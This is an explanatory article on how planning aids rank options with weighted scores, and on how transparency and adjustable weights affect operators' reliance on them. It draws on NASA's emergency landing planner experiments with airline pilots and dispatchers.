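# Transparency and adjustable weights in planning tools for human operators

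## How a planning aid ranks options, and what it means to rely on it well

A planning aid is software that generates or ranks options and recommends one to a human operator. The operator might be an airline dispatcher rerouting a flight that cannot land at its destination, a controller with more tasks than uncrewed vehicles, or a stock planner supplying forty shops from one warehouse. The software compares every option on several considerations at once, which people do slowly and inconsistently when time is short. The operator makes the final decision, partly because someone has to be accountable for it and partly because the operator often has information that the software lacks.

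Designers of these aids must decide how much of the calculation to show the operator, which is called transparency, and whether to let the operator change it, usually by adjusting the weight of each consideration. These two choices are easy to confuse. Whether either helps depends on what the calculation consists of, and in many of these tools it is a short sum.

### Scores, weights and a total

The aid compares options on factors such as fuel, distance, risk and cost. It scores each option on each factor, multiplies each score by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. The option with the highest total goes to the top of the list. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the formula as V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + (v3 × w3) + ..., where V is the option's overall value, each v is its score on one factor,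 each w is that factor's weight, and the weights add up to 1. NASA's diversion planner, which recommends airports when an aircraft has to change its destination, also combines weighted factor scores into a ranking, according to *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues.

In an invented case, a passenger has fallen seriously ill, and two airports are within reach. Both airports have a score from 0 to 1 on each of three factors, where 1 is best.

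| | Time to land | Medical care | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Airport B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Airport A scores 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.54 and Airport B scores 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.14 = 0.74, so the aid recommends B. The same numbers show why B leads by 0.20. It gains 0.30 on medical care and 0.02 on weather, and loses 0.12 because its flight is longer.

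The scores already contain judgements. The Government Analysis Function's guide gives the example of an emergency call system scored on how many calls it handles in an hour. Going from 80 to 100 calls adds 50 points out of 100, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, because extra capacity matters less once there is plenty. Someone chose that curve, and an operator who sees only the finished score doesn't see it. Zero on a factor is also just the bottom of a scale that someone chose, so only the differences between totals are meaningful, and B's total of 0.74 does not make it 1.4 times as good as A.

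If the weight on weather stays at 0.2 and time gets a weight of t, medical care gets 0.8 − t. A's total is then 0.36 + 0.6t and B's is 0.86 − 0.4t, and the two are equal at t = 0.5. Below that the aid recommends B, and above it A. Time started at 0.3, so its weight would have to rise by a fair amount, 0.2, before the advice changed. The recommendation alone does not show this. Other rankings are much easier to reverse. In a worked example in the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Moving ten of the hundred points of weight onto a single factor puts the runner-up ahead, 83 to 82.5.

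When there are too many options to list, as with routes for a fleet, the same kind of sum can serve as an objective function, the formula a planning algorithm is designed to maximize or minimize as it builds a plan. Changing a weight in the formula can then produce a plan that nobody had seen before.

When a tool adds up scores, a good score on one factor makes up for a bad score on another. Suppose airport C has perfect scores on time and medical care but a 0 on weather, because fog has closed it. Its total is 0.80, which beats both A and B. To guard against this, designers usually set a minimum for each factor and exclude any option that falls below it before adding up the scores. The sum also assumes that the trade-off between any two factors stays the same whatever the level of a third. Yet ten extra minutes in the air may be worth it to reach a better hospital when the tanks are full,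 and absurd when they are nearly empty. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to listen for "it depends" when they ask people for their preferences, since the phrase often means that this assumption has failed.

### A weight means nothing without its scale

Suppose the developers of the airport aid widen the medical scale to run from a bare airstrip to a leading cardiac centre. A's medical score stays at 0.3 and B's drops from 0.9 to 0.6, although neither hospital has changed. B's total becomes 0.62 − 0.1t, and the weight on time at which the ranking flips moves from 0.5 to about 0.37. An operator who sets that weight to 0.4 therefore gets airport B from the old version and airport A from the new one.

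The gap between the two hospitals shrank from 0.6 to 0.3, so each point of medical weight now has half as much effect. To get the old advice back, someone has to double the medical weight relative to the other two. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are then roughly 0.20, 0.67 and 0.13.

For this reason the UK guidance rejects weights based on importance alone. It gives the example of a family buying a car who care a lot about safety. If every car on their list has about the same safety record, safety can't help them choose and should get a low weight. In swing weighting, the procedure the guidance recommends, people look at the difference between the worst and best options on each factor and decide which of these swings matters most. They give that factor 100 and score the others relative to it. If medical care gets 100, time 60 and weather 40, dividing each by the total of 200 gives the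 weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the table above.

People are bad at adjusting their weights when the range of a factor changes. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected experiments that measured this with an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they do not adjust at all. Two of the studies found an average of 0.34. In another, people who simply rated importance scored 0.12, and those who used swing weighting scored 0.62.

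Monat also gives a car-buying example in which the failure determines which car wins. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer puts 0.7 of the weight on price. Stretching the prices to fill a scale from 0 to 10 gives the cheapest car a 10 and the most expensive a 0. The cheapest car then wins with a score of 7.0 against 4.1 and 3.0, although it is at most $200 cheaper than the others and is the worst or joint worst on everything else.

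Monat and the UK guidance address the same problem differently. The guidance keeps whatever scale the analysts choose and concentrates on getting the weights right, with a trained facilitator's help. Monat would instead fix the ends of the scale at what the decision-maker regards as very good and very bad in general, then let people state importance in the ordinary way, since they will do so anyway. Monat's remedy looks more practical for an aid in daily use, because a dispatcher handling a flight with a sick passenger has no facilitator and is likely to set a slider marked "medical" by how important medical care seems. If the software also restretches its scales to fit whichever airports are in range, the same slider position means something different in every emergency.

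### Options that no weights can select

A weighted sum can reject a balanced option however carefully the weights are set. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two factors. The third is a compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both factors. If the first factor has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the compromise loses at every setting of the weights. If it had scored 0.55 on both factors, it would win whenever w lay between 0.45 and 0.55.

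If the options are plotted as points, with one factor on each axis, using a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line in from the top right until it touches a point. The weights set the slope of the line. A point that sits in a dent, behind the line joining its neighbours, is never touched first. Options that some set of weights can select are called "supported". *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a language-model interface for problems with several goals, notes in an appendix that a weighted sum over a discrete list of options may miss the unsupported ones. Trying more weights does not help, as Alfaris explains in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a lecture for engineering students at MIT. Alfaris adds that evenly spaced weights often fail to give evenly spaced solutions, even where there is no dent.

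*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) compares several formulas for combining goals into one number. On a dented (non-convex) set of options, the weighted sum switched between the two extremes and skipped everything in the middle, which other formulas could reach. An operator adjusting the weights with a slider would see no change for a while, then a jump from the fastest plan to the safest. The control would seem broken, and the operator may reasonably conclude that no middle course exists. Ranking options by their worst score can find one, since a compromise whose worst score is 0.45 ranks above two extremes whose worst scores are 0. Showing the operator every option with its values on each factor also helps, because a person can pick an option that the weighted sum never would.

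### Seeing the working and changing it

An aid can show how it ranks options in several ways, and it may offer some without the others. It can show values, such as airport B being 25 minutes away with a cardiac unit four miles from the runway. It can give reasons, such as a line stating that B ranks first because its hospital outweighs the longer flight. It can show the weights, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It can also let the operator change those weights and rank the airports again.

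Showing the values for each option lets the operator catch bad data, such as a hospital that is still listed though it closed last year, but doesn't explain why option A lost. A stated reason does explain this, but a sentence about the hospital doesn't show how close A came to winning. Showing the weights reveals what the developers thought mattered, and an operator who disagrees with the weights can override the recommendation by hand. Only adjustable weights let the operator apply different weights in the aid and see how the ranking changes, including for options the operator had not considered. An experiment that adds all of these features to a screen at once can show that the combination helps, but not which features are responsible.

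The most common scheme for classifying the information a display should contain comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines three levels of information that a system can give its operator. The levels are based on situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next.

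- Level 1 is what: the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. In the airport case, "divert to B".
- Level 2 is why: the reasoning behind the proposal, with the constraints and trade-offs that went into it. Factor scores and weights belong here.
- Level 3 is what next: the expected result, the chance of success, and how uncertain both are. "Landing in 25 minutes, with a 90% chance of getting in on the first approach."

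Chen and colleagues meant the numbered levels as separate aspects, not as steps in a sequence. An operator in a hurry may do well with the proposal and its likely outcome, without the reasons. Chen and colleagues also expected that more information on the screen would take more effort to read, and they suggested that the software could offset some of that effort by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do mentally.

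*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) provides evidence that the levels serve different purposes. In its experiment, each participant used four versions of a display to watch a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better with all three levels than with only levels 1 and 2. Adding information about uncertainty improved neither further, and workload did not differ between the versions. The effects were modest, each accounting for six or seven per cent of the variation, and watching a robot is easier than choosing between plans under pressure.

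The same article gives an example of why an operator might need to change a plan's constraints as well as see them. A system's explanation lists x, y and z as the constraints its plan respects. The operator, who has an intelligence report that makes z irrelevant, tells the system to drop it. The operator needed the explanation to learn that z was shaping the plan, but that knowledge would have been of limited use without a way to remove the constraint.

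### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

A planning aid affects the flight through reliance, meaning whether the operator acts on its recommendation. Designers often hope that transparency will make operators trust an aid, but trust is an attitude and does not always match reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. A person may also trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever checking whether it is correct. Chen and colleagues were explicit that a display should lower trust in a system when it reveals that the system is unreliable. Trust that matches what a system can do is called calibrated trust, a term from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See.

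Each recommendation can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is misuse and rejecting right advice is disuse, terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced in 1997. Lee and See tied misuse to trusting too much and disuse to trusting too little.

Counting how often operators agree with the aid mixes these outcomes. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and two operators work through them all.

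| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 76 | 72 |
| Rejects right advice (disuse) | 4 | 8 |
| Accepts wrong advice (misuse) | 19 | 6 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 1 | 14 |
| Agrees with the aid | 95 | 78 |
| Responds appropriately | 77 | 86 |

The second operator agrees with the aid less often but makes better decisions. The first would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have been right 80 times.

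Chen and colleagues list a fifth outcome that complicates the bottom row, in which the operator rejects wrong advice and then makes a bad choice anyway. The second operator reaches 86 only if all 14 rejections lead to a good choice. If only 9 do, the figure drops to 81, barely ahead of the operator who accepts every recommendation, and if 8 do, the two tie. Rejecting a bad recommendation helps only if the operator can find something better, and a ranked list with visible values may help more with that than a single recommendation with an excellent explanation.

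Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from response bias in figures like these. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and response bias is the operator's general readiness to accept advice, whether right or wrong. The first operator accepts 95% of the right recommendations (76 of 80) and 95% of the wrong ones (19 of 20), so sensitivity is zero and the bias towards accepting is very strong. The second accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones.

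The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right advice the operator accepts, F is the share of wrong advice the operator accepts, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. d′ is 0 for the first operator and about 1.8 for the second. The matching measure of bias, −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), is about −1.6 for the first operator and about −0.4 for the second, where a negative number means a lean towards accepting.

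Bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice, is not a fault in itself. Some readiness to accept makes sense when four recommendations in five are right, and more reluctance makes sense when wrong advice could kill someone and a needless rejection wastes ten minutes. But the distinction between bias and sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, matters a great deal for judging transparency. A persuasive explanation can make operators more likely to accept both good and bad advice, which shifts their bias but leaves their sensitivity unchanged. A study that reports only agreement can mistake this for success.

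### How researchers measure reliance

Much of the research borrows a set-up from studies of human advice, in which a person makes a choice, receives advice and then makes a final choice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) covers the common measures. Advice acceptance is how often people accept the advice. The switch fraction is how often they abandon their first answer for the software's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures how far someone moves towards the advice. A planner who first ordered 100 units, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 has moved halfway. All three measure how much people rely on advice, but judging whether they should have relied on it also requires a record of which advice was good.

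Raees and Papangelis looked for studies that kept such a record. From 729 search results they selected 22 papers, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the software and eight how often they switched, alongside measures that account for whether the advice was correct. Thirteen measured over-reliance, which corresponds to misuse, but only eight measured under-reliance, or disuse.

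They found three ways of thinking about appropriate reliance. Ten studies used the traditional one, which considers only the advice and the final decision, as the table above does. This credits a person with good reliance whenever the aid agrees with a correct answer they already had. Ten other studies avoided this problem by also using the person's first answer. They measured how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. If an operator's first choice is wrong and the advice right in 20 cases, and the operator switches in 15, relative AI reliance is 0.75. If the first choice is right and the advice wrong in 10 cases, and the operator keeps it in 6, relative self-reliance is 0.6. The remaining two studies assessed whether the technology's overall influence on the person was good or harmful.

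These results may not apply to dispatchers or pilots, because 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, about 309 on average, and tasks such as sorting hotel reviews or naming birds. Seven studies used simulated advice. Explanations that list the features behind a recommendation, the closest thing in these studies to a display of factors, had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did showing how uncertain the software was. Interventions that made people think before accepting a recommendation, for instance by holding back the advice, did better.

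Planning aids also make reliance harder to measure. Most of the studies had a fixed correct answer for each case, but the airport example has none until someone decides how much ten minutes are worth against a better hospital. A is right if time deserves more than half the weight, and B is right otherwise. Adjustable weights let an operator who dislikes the recommendation move a slider until the aid recommends something else and then accept that, which a simple count will record as perfect agreement. Raees and Papangelis list the ability to contest or change the software's advice among the things that research on reliance has barely examined. Studies of adjustable weights have to compare the operator's final choice with the aid's initial recommendation, and they need a standard for a good decision that does not depend on the operator's weights.

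## Showing pilots why an airport was recommended

NASA has worked on a harder version of the choice between two airports, in which a damaged aircraft may have dozens of runways within reach. The crash of United Airlines flight 232 in July 1989 helped motivate the work. The DC-10's rear engine broke apart between Denver and Chicago, and the debris cut the hydraulic lines to the control surfaces. A flight instructor on board regained some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and the crew attempted a landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

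Engineers responded to such accidents with controllers that keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The crew then has to decide where to land, and damage can change the aircraft's handling so much that a pilot's experience becomes a poor guide. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) describes a planning aid for that decision.

### How the planner estimates risk

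The Emergency Landing Planner uses the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and remaining ability to turn, descend and slow down, along with data on terrain, storms, icing, turbulence and the runways in range. It finds a route to each runway and lists the options from least to most risky. It measures risk as the expected number of deaths, on board and on the ground, so it can compare a flight through a storm with an approach over a crowded suburb.

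Within each phase of the flight, the planner multiplies chances together. Meuleau and colleagues set the chance of an undamaged aircraft keeping control through light bad weather at 0.9 per nautical mile, and raised it to the power of the weather's severity, from 1 to 5. In the worst storms, the chance is therefore 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, over one mile and 0.35 over two. On the approach, visibility of three miles or more doesn't lower the chance of success, one mile gives 0.2, and half a mile gives zero. A runway needs about 40 feet of length for each knot of landing speed, after subtracting any headwind, and up to twice as much if it is wet or icy. Extra length doesn't raise the chance of a good landing. If an airport has no emergency services, the planner squares that chance, so 0.8 becomes 0.64.

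With this method, unlike a simple weighted sum, an excellent runway can't make up for an approach in thick fog. The method still depends on numbers that people chose. Meuleau and colleagues thought 0.59 might be too low, but kept it for the time being because it steered the planner away from serious storms. They wanted a rough way to order the options and did not intend to show pilots the numbers. They also asked whether pilots should be able to change the ranking criteria, but had no ready answer.

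In the cockpit, the list gave each option's airport, runway, runway length, distance and direction. Short codes beneath each entry marked the main risks, such as RL for runway length or CE for a low cloud ceiling. Pilots could open another page to read the weather at each airport. The small, colourless screen had no room to show how severe each risk was.

### Pilots and the 13,000-foot runway

*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes a 2010 NASA test of the planner in a full-motion simulator, with five crews of airline pilots hired for two days each. In each run the aircraft suffered damage in cruise, and the crew chose a landing site and usually flew until they touched down or lost control. Depending on the run, the crew had the full planner, a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, or a ranked list that ignored weather on the way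 and offered no route.

The planner helped when the weather was poor. In a few very difficult cases, crews took more than 20 minutes to decide with the simple list and four to five minutes with the planner. In mild weather it gave no measurable advantage, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and crews found it without the planner. Pilots preferred having the planner in both conditions and said it reduced their workload.

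Several crews, however, ignored the ranking and chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner had placed low on the list because of one-mile visibility in blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Almost every crew that tried to land there crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long, but it had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely. The 2009 formulas explain why a planner would rank them this way. An aircraft landing at 170 knots into a 30-knot headwind needs about 5,600 feet, so the extra 6,000 feet at Colorado Springs gave no benefit, while the poor visibility alone cut the chance of a good approach to a fifth.

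Meuleau and colleagues recommended training pilots to favour wind and weather over runway length, but acknowledged that five crews could provide little more than anecdotal evidence. The pilots' own judgement had some merit. When a damaged aircraft was hard to control, they avoided rough terrain near the approach path, a factor the planner did not consider. The researchers also concluded that the planner should give more weight to touchdown speed, because tyres are likely to burst at high speed.

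Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), another group at NASA and its contractors, drew a different lesson from the crashes. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, they suggested that pilots might have avoided the dangerous runways if they had known how dangerous those runways were. The screen showed crews the order of the options and codes for the main risks, but not whether a low-ranked option was slightly worse than the best one or would probably kill everyone on board.

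### A success probability, then reasons

Ho and colleagues tested the idea on 12 airline pilots, using slides instead of a simulator. Each pilot worked through six emergencies around Denver, two with each of three displays, and had no time limit. The planner's five best options appeared in random order so that pilots could not infer its ranking from the order.

- The control display gave the weather, runway, route map and airport facilities for each option.
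- The value display added the chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt, in a colour from blue (90% or more) to red (40% or less). A figure of 34% meant that the pilot would probably have to go around and try again, not that the aircraft would probably crash.
- The logic display also rated the route, the approach and the runway separately and gave a reason for each rating, for example that the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing.

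In three of the six emergencies, the pilots and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilots had information that the planner lacked: a passenger was ill, a windshield had shattered, or the cabin had lost pressure. The planner took no account of hospitals or repair facilities, so the airport with the safest landing might still be a bad place to take a sick passenger. The design was good for studying appropriate reliance because the planner's ranking was a sound guide in only three of the six emergencies.

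The pilots reported their trust by rating seven statements. Trust was highest with the logic display and lowest with the control display, and only the difference between those two was statistically reliable. The pilots' answers to a direct question about whether the planner was transparent did not differ reliably between the displays.

The pilots also judged how safe each option was. Their judgements matched the planner's more closely with the logic display than with the control display, but the match was poor throughout. Pilots tended to rate options as safer than the planner did, and some judged by their own skill, reasoning that they could fly a particular approach without trouble.

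Finally, each pilot ranked the five options, this time considering the reason for the diversion. The table gives the average correlation between the pilots' rankings and the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

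Pilots followed the planner much more closely when it had the relevant facts (0.67 on average, against 0.26), and this difference was reliable. The differences between displays were not reliable, so the pattern in the table may be chance, but it suggests that the two kinds of explanation work differently. When pilots saw only the success probability (the value display), they moved towards the planner's ranking when it was sound and kept their distance when it was not. When they also saw the reasons, they moved towards it in both situations. The gap between the two rows is about 0.6 for the value display and about 0.3 for each of the others. If this pattern held up in a larger study, it would mean that showing the probability helps pilots tell good advice from bad, while adding the reasons makes them readier to accept either.

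Ho and colleagues raised the same worry, that the reasons may have been too convincing. Their other explanation was that the three emergencies differed and pilots responded to them differently. With 72 rankings spread over six cells, there are too few data to tell which explanation is right.

Ho and colleagues also compared each pilot's ranking with an "expert" ranking, which was an aggregate of the same 12 pilots' answers. In the emergencies where the planner lacked a fact, agreement with the expert ranking fell from 0.72 with the control display to 0.48 with the logic display. The fall shows that pilots disagreed with each other more, perhaps because they put different values on a hospital or a repair shop. It isn't further evidence that the reasons led pilots to worse choices.

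Neither the display nor the planner's missing information changed how confident the pilots were. They gave high ratings throughout, both for their own choices and for the options offered, which Ho and colleagues attributed to the pilots' experience. Workload did not differ reliably either, although it was lowest with the value display. Pilots may have relied on the percentage in that display and spent less effort on the rest of the page.

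All 12 pilots preferred the logic display, and one said it had helped to catch something that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. That preference is hard to reconcile with the rankings, which do not show that the reasons helped pilots tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. The control display also gave no assessment of any option, so part of the later rise in agreement may have come only from pilots learning how the planner had rated each airport.

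### Six aircraft at once

NASA then built the planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool for operators on the ground. NASA was studying whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots on board if a ground operator helped in emergencies. The tool evaluates runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft, using weather reports, the aircraft's condition, terrain, runway details and the population under the approach path. It shows its top recommendation on a map, and the operator can ask for an evaluation of any other airport.

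In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots play this role, all but one with more than 10,000 flying hours. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, finding landing sites for six aircraft in each, which gave 432 decisions. The planner's explanations had three levels, each used in two scenarios. The baseline level showed the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. The value level added a success probability, and the logic level added reasons for it. At every level pilots could look up the data the planner had used.

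The researchers also varied how bad the situation was. For three aircraft in each scenario, the best option had a success probability between 0.8 and 1.0. For the other three, the best option had a probability between 0.4 and 0.65.

Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, analysed the trust ratings from this experiment. Trust was again highest with the reasons and lowest at the baseline, and the overall effect was statistically significant (F(2, 22) = 4.39, p < 0.05). They report 13 pilots, while Sadler and colleagues report 12. The order of the explanation levels also mattered, as pilots who had already used a version with more information trusted the baseline less. Some of the gain may therefore reflect annoyance at losing a feature, which an operator who had used only one version would not feel.

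### Verifying and exploring

Sadler and colleagues used the system logs to distinguish two kinds of checking that pilots did before deciding, verifying and exploring. Pilots verified a recommendation by opening the recommended airport's weather broadcast or approach chart to check whether the planner had assessed that airport correctly. They explored by looking at other airports to see whether one was better.

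Pilots verified 62–65% of recommendations at the baseline explanation level, but 28–44% when they saw a success probability, with or without reasons. The effect of explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Across all explanation levels, pilots verified 49% of recommendations for high-risk aircraft and 43% for low-risk ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Exploring followed another pattern.

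| Share of aircraft for which pilots explored other airports | Baseline | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The baseline column shows that the pilots treated both groups of aircraft alike. They could have looked up information such as the weather and the runways, but nothing in their behaviour suggests that they noticed which aircraft were in serious trouble. Once the probability appeared, they halved their searching for information about the safe aircraft and kept it up for those in trouble. This is the best evidence in the study that transparency was useful. An operator with six aircraft and little time has to decide which need more attention, and the probability gave the pilots a basis for that decision.

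Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimates, since they verified less even when the risk was high, yet did not accept that it had found the best airport. The researchers called for more work on why. Part of the reason may be that pilots can gain more from searching when the recommended airport is risky. If it has a 95% chance of a successful first landing, no other airport can improve on it by more than five percentage points. If it has a 50% chance, a better one might exist, and a pilot with even slight doubts about the ranking has good reason to look.

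The reasons made almost no difference to either kind of checking. Verification was 28–34% for low-risk recommendations and 41–44% for high-risk ones, with no real difference between the value and logic levels. Exploration differed by at most two percentage points. This is probably because the reasons covered only the route, approach and landing at one airport. They explained why that airport had a 55% chance but not why every alternative was worse, so pilots still had to ask about the alternatives one by one. Showing the second-best airport's probability next to the first's might have saved some of this effort, but the study did not include such a display.

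Showing the probability alone thus accounts for nearly all of the change in behaviour, but the version with reasons got the highest trust ratings. A designer who had collected only the trust ratings would have concluded that the reasons were the valuable part.

### Did pilots accept the advice more often?

Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that agreement with the planner increased with transparency, and in their conclusion that transparency played a significant role in that agreement. Their own test does not support this, because the effect of transparency was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the condition. With 12 pilots and acceptance already so high, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

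Risk level did have a significant effect on pilots' agreement with the recommendations (p = 0.046), but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section says agreement rose with risk, while the discussion says it fell, from 79–95% for low-risk aircraft to 73–86% for high-risk ones. The counts of pilots who accepted every recommendation are consistent with the discussion.

| Pilots (of 12) who accepted every recommendation | Baseline | Value | Logic |
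|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| High-risk aircraft | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The 2 in the bottom corner is intriguing because most pilots rejected the planner's choice at least once when the situation was bad and the display gave reasons. The reasons may have given them specific grounds to object, such as a crosswind they would rather not face. The opposite concern, that giving reasons persuades operators to accept recommendations, came from the 2014 study. Nobody tested this difference, and two studies of 12 pilots each are too small to show which account is right.

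A more serious limitation of the design is that the planner always recommended the least risky option it had found, and by its own estimates a better one never existed. Measured against those estimates, every recommendation was right, so every rejection counts as disuse, misuse is impossible, and an operator who accepted all 36 recommendations without looking at anything would get a perfect score. Verifying less was efficient under these conditions, but it would be dangerous with a planner working from an outdated weather report. The study can't show whether pilots would have caught such an error, because it didn't include any.

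The planner's estimates were also the only standard for judging pilots' choices. Sadler and colleagues reported which runways pilots chose, but not how any landing turned out. Neither they nor Ho and colleagues had pilots fly the approaches they picked, as the crews of 2010 had. The probability that led pilots to check less is derived from a model designed to rank options roughly. Pilots saw a precise percentage, such as 55%, with no indication of how uncertain it was.

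### What pilots and experts asked for

In interviews after the 2016 study, pilots complained most often about menus. To judge a recommendation properly, they had to open the weather broadcast and the approach chart separately for each airport. Many wanted the local weather always on screen and the recommended airport's charts shown with the recommendation. The extra work of opening menus affects how to interpret the checking figures, because some pilots may have skipped verification to save time rather than because they trusted the planner. If the evidence had been on the screen, a drop in verification would have been harder to detect and perhaps less worrying.

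One pilot suggested a way to improve how the planner chose airports, but it was more or less the method the planner already used. Sadler and colleagues took this as a sign that the display should do more to explain how the planner chooses an airport.

Most pilots said they had no general strategy for diversions, because each emergency is different. When asked what mattered most, they named the distance to the airport and whether their airline had staff and facilities there. The planner took distance into account, but airline facilities were not among its main factors, so a pilot who turned down the runway it rated safest for an airport with the airline's own mechanics was not necessarily making a mistake.

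The pilots in the 2014 study also wanted changes of this kind. They asked for more weight on thunderstorms, distance, maintenance problems and the aircraft's performance, and for a way to enter the type of diversion, such as medical or fuel. The calculation already included thunderstorms and distance, so the pilots either disagreed with the weights on these factors or had not realised that they were included. The planner had no input for the type of diversion, so a better explanation could not have met that request.

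Two experts who tried out the 2016 scenarios before the experiment also wanted to set how heavily the planner weighted crosswinds, approach weather, airport facilities and other factors, according to their own preferences or the needs of the situation. Meuleau and colleagues had raised that possibility in 2009 without settling it, and Brandt and colleagues later added sliders for it to the ground station.

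## Letting dispatchers and pilots change the weights

In the winter of 2016, five dispatchers and five airline pilots tried a NASA ground station that let one person follow a fleet of airliners. Whenever an aircraft had to divert, the planner recommended an airport. Participants found it useful but had trouble with its risk ratings. One complained, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing". Unsure whether it was weather, distance or time, this participant relied more on personal judgement.

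Battiste, Lachter and colleagues quote the remark in *Human-Automation Teaming* (2018) and mention that operators could already adjust the planner's weights in that version. If so, the participant could change the weights without knowing what the planner was doing with them. The redesign that followed showed the weights on the screen as sliders. It also let operators enter the type of diversion, an option pilots had asked for in the earlier explanation experiments.

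The NASA team wanted the planner and its operator to work together roughly as crew members do. The team took three principles from crew resource management, the approach airlines use to teach cockpit teamwork.

- Transparency: the operator can see what the software is doing and why.
- Two-way communication: crew members who know different things have to talk about how to reach their goals, so the operator needs a way to state priorities outright, without leaving the software to guess them.
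- Operator-directed execution: the operator decides which tasks to hand to the software and always takes the final action.

Showing the weights serves transparency, and letting the operator change them serves two-way communication.

### One medical emergency, step by step

Suppose a passenger on one of the aircraft falls critically ill. The operator opens a menu of 13 "plays", each a plan prepared in advance for one kind of event, and picks the one for medical emergencies. A checklist appears with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue. The planner starts at the same time, using weights its developers preset for this play. These weights make time to the airport and distance to medical care count for more than the other factors.

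The planner then shows a table with a column for each recommended airport and a row for each factor: risk, fuel, flying time, distance, services and medical care. Above the table are six sliders, one per factor, running from "min" to "max". In Brandt and colleagues' example, Cheyenne comes first because it has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is about ten miles from the runway. In the screenshot, the flight takes roughly 31 minutes to Cheyenne and 30 to Denver, so choosing Cheyenne adds about a minute in the air and shortens the ambulance trip by about seven miles.

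An operator who disagrees can drag the time slider up or the medical slider down and ask for a new ranking, which may put Denver first. NASA calls this negotiation in its slides on the project. Operators can also use the sliders to ask "what if" without intending to change anything. If Cheyenne stays first however far the time slider moves, the choice is safe as far as the time and medical factors go.

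Sliders give operators only a limited way to negotiate with the tool, though. An operator may learn by phone that the trauma centre in Cheyenne is full tonight, but no slider applies to a single hospital. Lowering the medical weight makes hospitals count for less at every airport, when the situation calls for the opposite. The operator would do better to ignore Cheyenne and read along the row to the next hospital.

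The designers also replaced the planner's numerical scores for each factor in the table, which pilots had found misleading, with real quantities, such as nautical miles, or short descriptions in English. Most people will find "trauma centre, 3 miles" easier to check than a score of 0.8. But without the scores, operators can't work out how far Cheyenne is ahead, and they can only find out how much a slider has to move to change the order by moving it. In a later test, pilots asked for better labels for the points along the sliders, among other improvements.

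### Six operators at a ground station

Four dispatchers, with a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots tested the redesigned station in the summer of 2016. Each trained for about three and a half hours, then worked two 50-minute scenarios, one with the new features and one without. In each scenario the operator followed up to 30 aircraft and handled about six diversions, for reasons such as bad weather or an open cargo door.

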